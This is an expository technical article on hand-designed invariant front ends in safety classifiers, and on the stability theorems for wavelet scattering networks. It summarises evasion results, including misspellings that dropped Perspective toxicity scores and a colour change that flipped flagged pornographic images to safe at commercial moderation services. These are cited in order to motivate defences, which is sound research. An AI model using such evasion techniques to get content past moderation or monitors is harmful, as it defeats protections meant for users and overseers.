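# Hand-designed invariant components in learned safety classifiers

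## What a fixed component in a learned safety classifier is

A safety classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Examples include content filters, malware scanners and the monitors that check requests to an AI system. Engineers usually build a classifier by fitting a model to a large set of labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. People who want to get harmful material past the classifier alter the material until it is labeled harmless. One proposed remedy is to design part of the classifier by hand and keep it fixed during training. This fixed component is chosen so that the usual alterations change its output little or not at all.

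An early case concerns Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 100%. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) altered nine insulting phrases from the service's demonstration page by misspelling or breaking up the offensive words. Doubling a single letter lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%. Across all nine phrases, scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, although any reader would still recognize the insult.

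The weakness has persisted. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not significantly improved since that attack. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) notes that altered text can push state-of-the-art toxicity classifiers to near-zero accuracy.

Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spell checker before the classifier, but warned that this might cause more false alarms. A spell checker with a fixed dictionary is about the simplest example of a fixed component.

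### Front end and back end

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, give the arrangement a compact form, which in slightly changed letters is

f(x) = g(a(x)).

Here x is the raw input, such as a comment. The front end a turns x into a representation, such as the comment with its spelling corrected. The back end g, a learned model, turns this representation into a verdict. To train the system, engineers pass every training example through a and then fit g to the results as usual, so g can be any kind of model.

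If a(x) = a(x′), then f(x) = f(x′), because g receives the same input both times. The protection comes from this fact, which holds regardless of what g learned in training or how skilled the attacker is.

A component is "fixed" if nobody fitted it to the classification task, though it may still contain data. Jones and colleagues, for example, built their front end from a list of frequent words, grouping words that share possible typos, without using any task labels. Splitting a classifier in two does not protect anything by itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes every classifier as a feature mapping followed by a decision function, and counts the inner layers of a neural network as such a mapping. Protection depends on whether the designer can guarantee something about a.

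*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), for example, puts a canonicalizer, a set of rules that maps variant spellings to one standard form, in front of a learned Polish safety classifier. The rules replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, repair odd spacing, collapse repeated characters and turn digits back into letters. Across six kinds of altered text, the share of the classifier's label predictions that flipped fell from 8.7% to 3.0% with the canonicalizer. For look-alike letters, it fell to zero. The rules deliberately don't restore missing Polish accent marks, and the flip rate for text missing them stayed at 2.6%.

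### The terms of the argument

*Evasion* means changing a harmful input so that the classifier passes it but it still serves the sender's purpose. The doubled letter is an example. Deleting the insult would also lower the score, but it isn't evasion because the message would no longer do what the sender wanted.

A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends specifying all three. For a comment filter, the threat model might be that the sender wants to publish an abusive comment, knows how the filter works, and can change one character in each word. Carlini and colleagues argue that the attacker should normally be assumed to know everything about the defense except small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a cryptographic key.

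This gives three kinds of accuracy. B(x) is the set of all versions of x that the threat model permits, including x itself. As an example, a filter might receive 100 messages.

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of untouched inputs with the right verdict. If the filter gets 95 of the messages right, it is 95%.
- *Attacked accuracy* is the share it still gets right after one particular attack has chosen an altered version of each. If 60 survive, it is 60%.
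- *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right on every version in B(x). If only 40 messages have no version that fools the filter, it is 40%.

An attack can miss a version that would have fooled the classifier, so attacked accuracy can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower. The gap may be large, because B(x) is usually too big to search exhaustively. Ten words with 50 possible typos each give about 10¹⁷ versions of one sentence. If a fixed front end maps all those versions to a few encodings, a tester can run g on each encoding and compute robust accuracy exactly, as Jones and colleagues did.

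A *certificate* is a proof that no change to a given input, within stated limits, can alter the classifier's verdict. Suppose a filter flags anything scoring above 0.5, scores an image at 0.8, and has a *Lipschitz constant* of 1, meaning that its score never changes by more than the input does. Then no change smaller than 0.3 can get that image through. The certificate does not establish that the verdict was right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate for every input, and that an input somebody has already tampered with can get one too.

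*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is complete, using knowledge of the defense and constrained only by the threat model. For example, a sender might learn that a filter contains a spell checker and look for spellings that the checker doesn't change. Górski and colleagues admit that they didn't test their canonicalizer against adaptive attacks. It reversed alterations that they had generated themselves, so the 3.0% probably makes it look more effective than it is.

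*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, such as misspelled insults labeled "insult". It is the main learned alternative to a fixed component. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists it among three classes of defense that have proved resilient, but adds that it usually lowers clean accuracy and greatly increases the computation needed for training. In *VanillaBench* (2026), models hardened against changes of at most 8 steps per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, reach 82–94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary reference model reaches 99.44%. The hardened models' robust accuracy is 27–64%, though this is strictly attacked accuracy because it was measured with AutoAttack, a standard attack suite.

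The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 harmless comments, the rate is 2%. The rate depends on both the classifier and the inputs. With the same thresholds, the Polish classifier flagged 10.9% of the harmless texts in a cyberbullying benchmark and 85.5% of those in a benchmark built from moderation decisions.

### Three properties a designer can build in

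*Invariance*, the strictest condition, requires a(x′) = a(x) for every permitted change from x to x′, so all variants produce the same output and the verdict cannot change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives an example from Windows programs, where an attacker can replace one file-opening call, CreateFile, with a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. This swap changes separate counts of the two calls by −1 and +1 but leaves their combined count unchanged.

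*Stability* only limits the movement. For some constant L,

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars measure distance. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the front end, and a front end with L of at most 1 is *nonexpansive*: it never pushes two inputs further apart. Scattering networks, fixed stacks of wavelet filters, absolute values and averaging, come with a proof of this kind. Stability is weaker than invariance in one important way. The back end now receives something slightly different from before, and a back end that reacts sharply to slight differences can still change its verdict. (Jones and colleagues use the word in another sense, for how few encodings the typos of a word can reach. When that number is one, the result is invariance.)

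*Monotonicity* constrains the direction of a change in the score rather than its size. Here x ≤ x′ means that an attacker can turn x into x′ through permitted changes, typically additions. The designer wants f(x) ≤ f(x′), so that additions never lower the harm score. This requires a front end that turns additions into equal or larger feature values and a back end that never lowers the score when a feature value increases. The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from raising a harmless file's score, but malware authors have little reason to do that.

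| Property | Text | Images | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Replace look-alike letters with one standard letter | Keep brightness, discard color: color changes at equal brightness vanish | Count interchangeable system calls as one feature |
| Stability | Count words: replacing one word moves the counts by at most 2 in total | Average blocks of pixels: if no pixel moves by more than ε, no average does | Record each byte value's share of the file: adding n bytes to N moves a share by at most n/(N + n) |
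| Monotonicity | Add up nonnegative weights for listed threats: friendly words subtract nothing | Score every patch and keep the highest: an added border leaves the old patches in place | Count imported functions and let the score only rise with the count |

All three properties limit the back end. Jones and colleagues call the opposing requirement *fidelity*: the encoding must keep enough information for the task. A front end that maps every sentence to the same code is perfectly invariant but useless. How much a front end can discard depends on the task. In their example, a classifier that decides whether a number is even can treat 2 and 6 as the same input, but one that needs the remainder after division by 3 must distinguish them. Similarly, a designer who discards color from images assumes that color never separates a harmful image from a harmless one.

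### Why images, text and programs need different threat models

Research on images usually lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The reasoning is that a change nobody can see cannot make a harmful picture harmless, so the verdict should not change either. This limit is easy to state and fits stability well, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe even this "toy" version of the problem as largely unsolved.

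Real attackers may not respect the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The viewers are on the streamer's side and tolerate cropping or an added background as long as they can follow the fight. The streamer has to preserve the content but doesn't have to hide the changes. More recently, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) showed that visible changes can work against commercial moderation services. It applied one obvious color change to pornographic images that three services had flagged. The verdict switched to safe for 44.0% of the images at Amazon's service, 8.1% at OpenAI's and 6.3% at Google's. A certificate that covers only tiny pixel changes would not have prevented any of these errors.

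Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is highly limited, but defend it as a minimum, arguing that a classifier that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail on realistic ones. That seems right, though it justifies using the test only to reject defenses, not to approve them.

An image can be changed slightly at every pixel without anyone noticing, but text consists of separate symbols, and changing one character can produce a different word. Threat models for text therefore list permitted edits, such as one typo per word or a swap between similar-looking letters, assuming that a reader will still understand the message. Invariance works well for the listed edits but doesn't cover any others, and a sender can always rephrase. The problem is harder when the text is a prompt meant to draw harmful output from a language model, because the attacker can use any input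 that works, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound on the attacker exists in this setting.

An attacker can pad a malware file without limit as long as it still runs and does its damage, because, as Gimenez and colleagues observe, the victim does not inspect its bytes. Adding 9 megabytes to a 1-megabyte program can change any byte's share by up to 0.9, so the stability bound for the byte-share example in the table is too loose to give any protection. The shares are also not monotone, since padding with other bytes lowers a given byte's share.

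Malware authors face different limits. They can easily add an imported function, but removing one generally requires the source code, which a buyer of ready-made malware may not have. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that any attack on real objects must specify: the available transformations, the behavior to preserve, how plausible the result must look when inspected, and which non-learned preprocessing it must survive. This preprocessing is the fixed front end from the attacker's side. For example, a detector that removes dead code before classification defeats every evasion that relies on dead code.

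### What the evidence has to supply

Whether a fixed component is worth having depends on how much evasion it prevents, compared with the same classifier without it, and how much performance it loses when nobody is attacking. It can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, increase false positives, remove distinctions the system could otherwise draw, and add computing time. Measuring only one of these effects can mislead, because a filter that flags everything is impossible to evade. Similarly, 97% of the texts in Górski and colleagues' test set are labelled "crime", and a classifier that always answers "crime" scores 0.910 on micro F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms whose maximum is 1.

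Proofs can settle the first quantity for every change inside the threat model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but not for changes outside it. For example, Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance-based certificates are unlikely to cover a simple rotation of the image.

Experiments can test any change that someone can carry out, and they measure both quantities. However, they can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for on purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. How much a low evasion rate shows therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to raise it, and Carlini and colleagues give very little weight to tests with non-adaptive attacks.

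NIST describes a study of real attacks on a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages on which the detector was uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimization. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed, so it shows the attackers' methods better than their success rate.

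## Proofs that scattering networks are stable

A scattering network is a front end for images and sounds that has no trained parameters. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) derives its design from several requirements. The output should stay the same when a picture shifts sideways, and change only slightly when the picture bends, stretches or picks up faint noise. It should also keep the fine detail that a classifier needs, a requirement Jones and colleagues call fidelity. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting them all at once is difficult.

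The norm of a signal x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and ‖x‖² is the signal's energy.

### Why the Fourier transform is unstable

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of pure waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). Shifting the signal moves the crests but leaves the strengths unchanged. The *Fourier modulus* keeps only the strengths, so it is exactly invariant to translation.

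Stretching a signal slightly, however, can change its Fourier modulus a lot. Consider a tone of 1,000 Hz (cycles per second) that swells and fades along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second. Its Fourier modulus is a peak at 1,000 Hz with a standard deviation of only 0.16 Hz. Playing the recording 1% too slowly moves the peak to 990 Hz. The old and new peaks don't overlap, so the distance between the two moduli is about 1.4‖x‖, as large as for two unrelated tones. The same stretch gives a distance of about 0.43‖x‖ for a 10 Hz tone and only about 0.05‖x‖ for a 1 Hz tone.

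Mallat's general rule is that, for small movements of the peak, the distance grows in proportion to the stretch multiplied by the frequency. Frequencies have no upper limit, so any stretch, however slight, completely separates the two peaks if the tone is high enough. Therefore no single Lipschitz constant can bound the distance in terms of the stretch at every frequency.

Canonicalizing position has the same defect. A program could find an anchor point in each image, such as where some filter responds most strongly, and shift the image to put that point at the origin. The result is exactly invariant to shifts. However, *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) shows that the distance between two images aligned in this way is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier moduli, so this alignment is just as unstable at high frequencies. The Fourier modulus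 also discards too much. A single click and a tone that sweeps steadily through all frequencies sound nothing alike, but both have a constant Fourier modulus.

### Wavelets

A wavelet is a short burst of a wave, with a few oscillations that swell and die away. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, which is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^(iξ·u) − C₂) e^(−|u|²/(2σ²)).

Here u is a position in the image, ξ sets the frequency and direction of the wave, and σ sets the length of the burst. The small correction C₂ makes the values of ψ add up to zero. The wavelet's real and imaginary parts are roughly the same burst, a quarter of a cycle apart.

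To filter a signal x with the wavelet ψ, a program slides the wavelet along the signal, multiplies the two at each position and adds up the products. The result, written x ⋆ ψ, measures how strongly x oscillates near each position at about the wavelet's frequency and in its direction. Squeezing and rotating one wavelet produces a family of wavelets. Squeezing a wavelet to half its length doubles both its frequency and the width of the frequency band it responds to, so each band's width is proportional to its frequency.

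This proportion removes the instability. Suppose a wavelet responds most strongly at 1,000 Hz, and its response follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 250 Hz. A stretch that lowers a tone from 1,000 to 990 Hz reduces the response by less than 0.1%. At 1,250 Hz, where the response curve is steepest, the same stretch lowers the tone to 1,237.5 Hz and raises the response from 0.61 to 0.64 of its maximum. For a tone 100 times higher, the wavelet with a band 100 times wider gives the same figures, so the change now depends on the stretch and no longer on the frequency.

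The tradeoff is lower precision, because a single wide band cannot distinguish 1,000 Hz from 990 Hz, whether the difference comes from a slow tape or a different instrument.

### From wavelets to the scattering transform

Wavelet outputs are stable under small stretches but not invariant to shifts, because x ⋆ ψ shifts when x does. Averaging over a window would remove this dependence on position, but x ⋆ ψ oscillates around zero, so its average is close to zero for every input. Mallat notes that any linear translation-invariant quantity computed from wavelet outputs is zero, so the network needs a nonlinear step before it averages.

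That step is the modulus, which replaces each complex value a + ib with √(a² + b²). It removes the rapid oscillation and leaves the envelope. For the 1,000 Hz tone, the modulus is a smooth swell lasting a few seconds, whose average is not zero. Bruna and Mallat explain that any operation that commutes with deformations, preserves the norm and never increases distances must be the modulus, up to a constant factor of absolute value 1.

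The network then averages with a bell-shaped window φ_J, whose width is proportional to 2^J pixels. The coefficients of the first three orders are

order 0: x ⋆ φ_J

order 1: |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ_J

order 2: ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ_J,

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ run over the scales and orientations in the wavelet family. Order 0 is a blurred copy of the image. Order 1 gives the average strength of each kind of oscillation around each position. The averaging discards how that strength varies within the window, and order 2 recovers part of this by filtering the envelope with a second wavelet. Two tones at 1,000 and 1,010 Hz, for instance, fall into one band and produce an envelope that pulses ten times a second. A second wavelet tuned to about 10 Hz detects the pulsing. Higher orders repeat the same steps. Bruna and Mallat show two visibly different images with the same order-1 coefficients, which order 2 distinguishes.

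The envelope varies more slowly than the wave inside it, so the program only needs second wavelets of lower frequency than the first. With 6 orientations and J = 3, this leaves 1 coefficient of order 0, 18 of order 1 and 108 of order 2 at each position. Since the window is 8 pixels wide, the program can keep one position in every 8 in each direction, which comes to about two numbers per pixel of the original image. The learned back end receives the complete list, written S_J x.

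### Additive changes and energy

Mallat's simplest result is that the transform is nonexpansive. For any two signals x and y,

‖S_J x − S_J y‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

The condition is that, at every frequency, the squared responses of the window and all the wavelets, suitably weighted, add up to at most 1. Filtering then cannot increase the energy of the difference between two signals. The modulus cannot increase it either, because the absolute values of two complex numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves. Each layer outputs one part of the remaining difference and passes the rest on, so the energy of the difference, summed over the outputs of all layers, is at most what it was for the inputs.

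For a safety classifier, this guarantee means that the scattering front end will not amplify an attacker's noise, but not that it will reduce it. If an attacker adds noise of norm 5 to an image, the pixels move by 5 and the scattering coefficients move by at most 5. Raw pixels satisfy the same bound, since a front end that does nothing is also nonexpansive.

Mallat also proved that the transform preserves energy, ‖S_J x‖ = ‖x‖, because a front end that maps everything to zero is nonexpansive too. Preserving energy requires the squared responses to add up to exactly 1. The Morlet wavelet that Bruna and Mallat used does not quite meet this condition, because its sums range from 0.75 to 1. Mallat's proof also needed a technical "admissibility" condition on the wavelet, which he confirmed numerically for a cubic-spline wavelet in one dimension. Images need wavelets in two dimensions, and Getter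 (2026), in *Universal Admissibility for Scattering Transforms*, knew of no wavelet in two or more dimensions for which anyone had rigorously verified admissibility.

Getter then proved that energy is preserved without that condition, for every suitably integrable family of filters whose squared responses add up to 1, provided that the averaging filter does not vanish at frequency zero. After a modulus, every signal inside the network is nonnegative, so its values cannot cancel when averaged. The averaging filter therefore captures some energy at every layer. Getter shows that if a fixed amount of energy always remained, the filter would have to capture at least some fixed amount at every layer. The total captured would eventually exceed the signal's finite energy, so the remaining energy must shrink to zero.

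Real networks stop after two or three orders, and the theory offers weaker guarantees for these truncated networks. *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* (2016) informally describes each modulus as moving energy to roughly half its previous frequency or lower, until the averaging window captures it, which suggests that a few layers should be enough. But *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) established that no general rate of energy decay exists. For two-dimensional inputs with one square-integrable derivative, Getter's bound on the norm of what remains after N layers falls only as 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many layers.

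Truncation loses much less energy on photographs. Bruna and Mallat measured the energy in Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, using spline wavelets. With J = 3, orders 0 to 2 held 99.75% of it. With J = 7, where the window is much larger, orders 1 and 2 held about 95%. These are averages over ordinary pictures, so they don't bound what a truncated network could miss in a picture built to exploit it. The nonexpansive bound still holds after truncation, since dropping coefficients cannot increase distances.

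A network that preserves energy can also give two different inputs almost the same representation. For example, if x is a fine pattern of light and dark around a medium gray, with gray counted as zero, then swapping light and dark gives −x, which is 2‖x‖ away from x. But |−x ⋆ ψ| = |x ⋆ ψ|, so all coefficients from order 1 upward are identical. Only order 0 can differ, and it is nearly zero for both because the pattern averages out.

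### Shifts

Mallat's theorem on translation states that for any fixed shift, the distance between the representations of a signal and its shifted copy tends to zero as J grows. Every step of the network commutes with shifts, so shifting the input only shifts the output. The output is an average over a window about 2^J pixels wide, and it changes little when it moves by a small fraction of that width. For a network with m orders, the distance is at most

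C · m · ‖x‖ · |c| / 2^J,

where c is the shift and C is a constant that depends on the filters. Doubling the window halves the bound. Mallat's proof of the limit relied on the admissibility condition, but Getter notes that later work has removed this requirement.

At any finite J, the invariance is only approximate. Bruna and Mallat (2011), in *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations*, selected J = 3 for handwritten digits because it gave the fewest errors on held-out training examples. They note that the resulting window suits shifts and distortions of about 8 pixels, which is compatible with those in the digits. A one-pixel shift is an eighth of that window, but a 40-pixel shift is five windows, which is too large for the bound to be useful. A back end would then have to learn to recognize the same pattern of coefficients in a different place.

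Larger windows can also make harmful and harmless images harder to tell apart. Mallat proved that the distance between the representations of any two signals never increases as J grows, and this applies to a harmful image and a harmless one as well as to a harmful image and its shifted copy.

### Smooth deformations

A deformation moves each point of an image by its own amount. If τ(u) is the displacement at position u, the deformed image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). A constant τ is a shift, while a τ that grows steadily across the image is a stretch. Mallat's main stability theorem covers displacements that are twice differentiable and whose gradient is at most 1/2. Under that limit, the displacements of two nearby points differ by at most half the distance between them, so the image can't fold or tear. For a network with m orders,

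‖S_J x_τ − S_J x‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · ( ‖τ‖/2^J + ℓ · ‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖ ).

Here ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement, ‖∇τ‖ is the largest gradient, and ‖Hτ‖ measures how abruptly the gradient changes. The factor ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest difference between any two displacements to ‖∇τ‖, or 1 if that logarithm is less than 1.

Suppose someone stretches a picture 256 pixels wide by 2%, holding the left edge in place. The right edge moves by 5.12 pixels and the gradient is 0.02 everywhere, so ‖Hτ‖ is zero. With a window of 8 pixels, the displacement term is 5.12/8 = 0.64 and the gradient term is about 0.11. With a window as wide as the picture, the displacement term falls to 0.02. The theorem's bound is therefore smallest for large windows, which also discard the most information about position.

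The proof compares deforming an image before transforming it with transforming it first and deforming the result. The order makes no difference for the modulus, which treats each point separately. It makes little difference for a wavelet filter, because a wavelet is short, and over a short distance a smooth deformation is close to a shift plus a slight stretch. The shift has no effect on the comparison, and the wavelets' wide frequency bands keep the effect of the stretch small. Mallat bounds the remaining difference and adds it up over the layers, which produces the factor m. He then uses the averaging window to bound the effect of deforming the output.

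Mallat proves that C exists but gives no value for it. The theorem therefore shows how the distance grows with the deformation but not its size in any particular case, so a designer can't compute a certificate from it directly. Chung (2026), in *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering*, gives explicit constants for a related one-dimensional network that replaces the wavelet filters with an average over randomly placed grids of intervals. For the simplest wavelet, a single step up and down, the discrepancy between the two procedures before the final averaging is at most 10.4 · (J + 1) · ‖∇τ‖ · ‖x‖, where J + 1 is the number of scales. With four scales and a 1% stretch, this bound is 0.42‖x‖, which is large for such a small change, although the true discrepancy may be much smaller. Chung also proves that for smoother wavelets and twice-differentiable deformations, the bound need not grow with the number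 of scales.

The bound is the right order of magnitude, at least for stretches. Mallat shows that stretching a signal by a factor close to 1 + s moves the representation by at least s‖x‖/2. The network is deliberately stable under stretching but not invariant to it. Bruna and Mallat point out that a large enough deformation turns a handwritten one into a seven, so a representation invariant to all deformations could not separate the two digits.

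For blurry images, much of this protection is available without wavelets. If x has no sharp edges, a small displacement barely changes its pixel values, and a nonexpansive front end does not enlarge that change. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (Getter and Trapasso, 2026) gives the bound as 2‖τ‖ · ‖∇x‖, where ∇x is the gradient of the image. This bound becomes useless for images full of edges and fine texture, where ∇x is very large. The scattering design has the advantage here because Mallat's bound for a fixed number of orders depends on the image only through ‖x‖, so sharp detail does not weaken it.

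### Rougher deformations

Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, asked how smooth τ has to be. They found that two derivatives are more than the theorem needs. It is enough that τ has a gradient and that this gradient varies in a controlled way, so that between two points a distance r apart it changes by at most a constant times r^α, for some α between 0 and 1. The bound keeps its form, with the smallest such constant in place of ‖Hτ‖. (They also noticed that Mallat's proof seems to need filters that die away slightly faster than Mallat had assumed.)

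The bound fails if the displacement is small but its gradient is not. The counterexample starts with a signal that is a steadily rising ramp and deforms it with a fine ripple, τ(u) = −(A/N) sin(Nu), which fades out toward the ends of the ramp. On a ramp, height equals position, so moving each point sideways by a ripple adds the same ripple to the height. The deformed signal therefore contains a wave of frequency N that the original lacked. This wave must change the network's output, because the network preserves energy and the wave lies in different frequency bands from the ramp.

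Nicola and Trapasso then shrink the signal and the ripple together, and scale up the signal's height so that its norm stays the same. The largest displacement goes to zero, but the gradient does not, and the distance between the two representations never falls below a fixed positive number. Limiting how far points move therefore does not guarantee stability.

The case where τ has a bounded but possibly discontinuous gradient lies between these results. Nicola and Trapasso left it open and called the natural bound out of reach. But in one dimension, for signals with no frequencies above R, they proved the bound up to an extra factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of R.

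Random jitter, which moves neighboring pixels in unrelated directions, is rougher still. *Generalized moduli of continuity under irregular or random deformations via multiscale analysis* (2021) makes no assumption about smoothness. It compares the displacement with the scale of the finest detail in the signal. Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant is stable when the displacement is much smaller than that scale, but even a scattering network can be unstable when the displacement is much larger. One-pixel jitter may therefore be harmless in a blurred photograph, but Mallat's theorem does not guarantee stability to the same jitter on a page of fine print.

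### Narrower frequency bands

Since wide bands lose precision, a designer might prefer narrower ones. Image processing has several families of filters with narrower bands, including curvelets, shearlets and wave atoms, which represent edges or oscillating textures more efficiently than wavelets do. Getter and Trapasso proved that, under mild conditions on the filters, all filter geometries with narrower bands than wavelets share a weakness.

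For wave atoms, the width of a band grows like the square root of its frequency. At frequency 10,000, a band is about 100 wide, so a smooth deformation with a gradient of about 1% is enough to push a wave into the next band. At frequency 1,000,000, a gradient of 0.1% is enough. Getter and Trapasso constructed signals of norm 1 and smooth deformations that shrink to zero, along with all their derivatives, but still change the order-1 coefficients by at least a fixed amount. With wavelets, it takes a large deformation, with a gradient of order 1, to push a wave out of its band.

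Narrow bands give a stable transform when the input is smooth enough. Getter and Trapasso determined exactly how smooth it must be. The narrower the bands, the less high-frequency content the input may have. Designers of a safety filter can't control how smooth its inputs are, so the wavelet result is more useful for that purpose.

### Crops, overlays and paraphrases

All these theorems bound the distance between two representations. They don't involve labels, so they apply equally to a slight deformation that leaves a handwritten 1 legible and a slight deformation that turns an ambiguous 1 into a 7. Whether a small distance leaves the predicted label unchanged depends on the classifier applied to the representations.

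They are also informative only for changes that are small by the measure the proofs use. Suppose a grayscale image has 256 × 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 8/255, which is hard to notice, is an additive change of norm about 8. A caption that covers 5% of the pixels and changes each by 0.5 has a norm of about 29. The nonexpansive bound still holds for the caption, but it allows the representation to move more than three times as far, even though the picture remains recognizable. The obvious color change that Alecci and colleagues used against commercial moderation services is similar because it alters a large share of the pixels by a large amount.

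Cropping removes part of the image, which no displacement of the remaining points can describe, so it counts as an additive change as large as the part removed. If the lost border held 10% of the image's energy, the bound allows the representation to move by up to √0.1, or about 32%, of the image's norm. Enlarging the cropped image to its original size adds a stretch to this change.

Text fits the deformation theorem even less well, because the theorem assumes a signal on a continuous line or plane, whose points can move by small amounts. Replacing an insult with a synonym isn't such a movement, so there is no τ to which the theorem could apply. One could number the letters and apply the nonexpansive bound to the numbers, but the size of the change would then depend on the numbering rather than the meaning.

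## When a stable front end protects the final verdict

Mallat's theorems limit how much a scattering representation can change when someone alters an image. How much the score can then change also depends on the learned back end.

### The composition rule

Let L_a be the Lipschitz constant of the front end and L_g that of the back end's score. For any two inputs,

|g(a(x)) − g(a(x′))| ≤ L_g · ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_a · ‖x − x′‖.

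The first step applies the definition of L_g to the two representations, and the second applies the definition of L_a to the two inputs. The Lipschitz constant L of the whole classifier is therefore at most L_g · L_a.

The argument works for any number of stages. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) proves a version for scattering networks and other convolutional networks, in which the bound is the square root of a product with one factor per layer. To find a layer's factor, add the squared responses of its filters at each frequency and take the largest sum. From the second layer on, a factor below 1 is replaced by 1. Mallat's wavelets keep every factor at 1, which gives the nonexpansive bound. Learned filters have no such limit, and ten layers with a factor of 4 each give a bound of √(4¹⁰) = 1,024.

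A harmful input that scores m above the threshold therefore has a certified radius of m/L, because an attacker has to lower its score by m and no shorter change can do that. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same radius for classifiers with several classes, where m is the gap between the top class's score and a rival's.

If a nonexpansive front end feeds a back end with L_g = 50, a harmful image that scores 2 above the threshold has a guaranteed radius of 2/50 = 0.04. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, a common limit in this research, makes a change of length 8/255 · √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than 43 times the radius. A change of length 0.04, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than a fifth of one brightness step. The front end's proof is still correct,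 but the verdict has no useful protection. With the same margin, the back end would need an L_g of at most 1.15 to cover the attacker's full range.

Shrinking the representation doesn't help protect the verdict. If a front end divides every value by 10, L_a falls to 0.1, but a back end trained on the smaller values can learn weights ten times larger, which cancels the reduction. The protection depends only on the ratio m/L, and training affects both m and L.

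The product of the Lipschitz constants can also overstate the danger, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that an evasion exists. Suppose a front end keeps one number as it is and divides a second by 10, and the back end adds the first to ten times the second. The front end's constant is 1 and the back end's is about 10, so their product is about 10. But the whole system just adds the two original numbers, so its constant is √2, or about 1.4, and the composition rule gives a radius about seven times too small.

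A theorem in *SIFT* (2026) gives conditions under which some verdicts must flip when texts are reworded. It concerns detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Rewording a text without changing its meaning can shift an irrelevant feature, such as length, and so move the detector's score. If the shift is equally likely to go either way and is independent of the margin, which is the score's distance from the threshold, then the share of verdicts that flip is at least about half the share of texts whose margin is smaller than the amount the score moves. For example, if rewording moves scores by 1.5 and 40% of texts lie within 1.5 of the threshold, at least about 20% of verdicts flip. The factor of one half applies to accidental variation, in which half the shifts move scores away from the threshold, but not to an attacker, who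 would choose the direction.

### Exact invariance holds for any back end

When two inputs have the same representation, the back end gives them the same verdict, however large its Lipschitz constant L_g is, because it receives the same input both times. This holds even for a back end with no finite Lipschitz constant, such as a decision tree, whose score jumps when a feature crosses a cutoff. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the back end without checking this guarantee again.

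A front end by itself guarantees the same verdict for two inputs only if it gives them identical representations. If the representations differ at all, some function assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and the front end does not prevent training from producing such a function.

Small imperfections in an invariance matter. A program can usually shift an image by whole pixels without changing any values, but to rotate it by 10 degrees, it has to compute new pixel values between the old ones. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) note in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that models with a built-in symmetry can lose it through this kind of interpolation.

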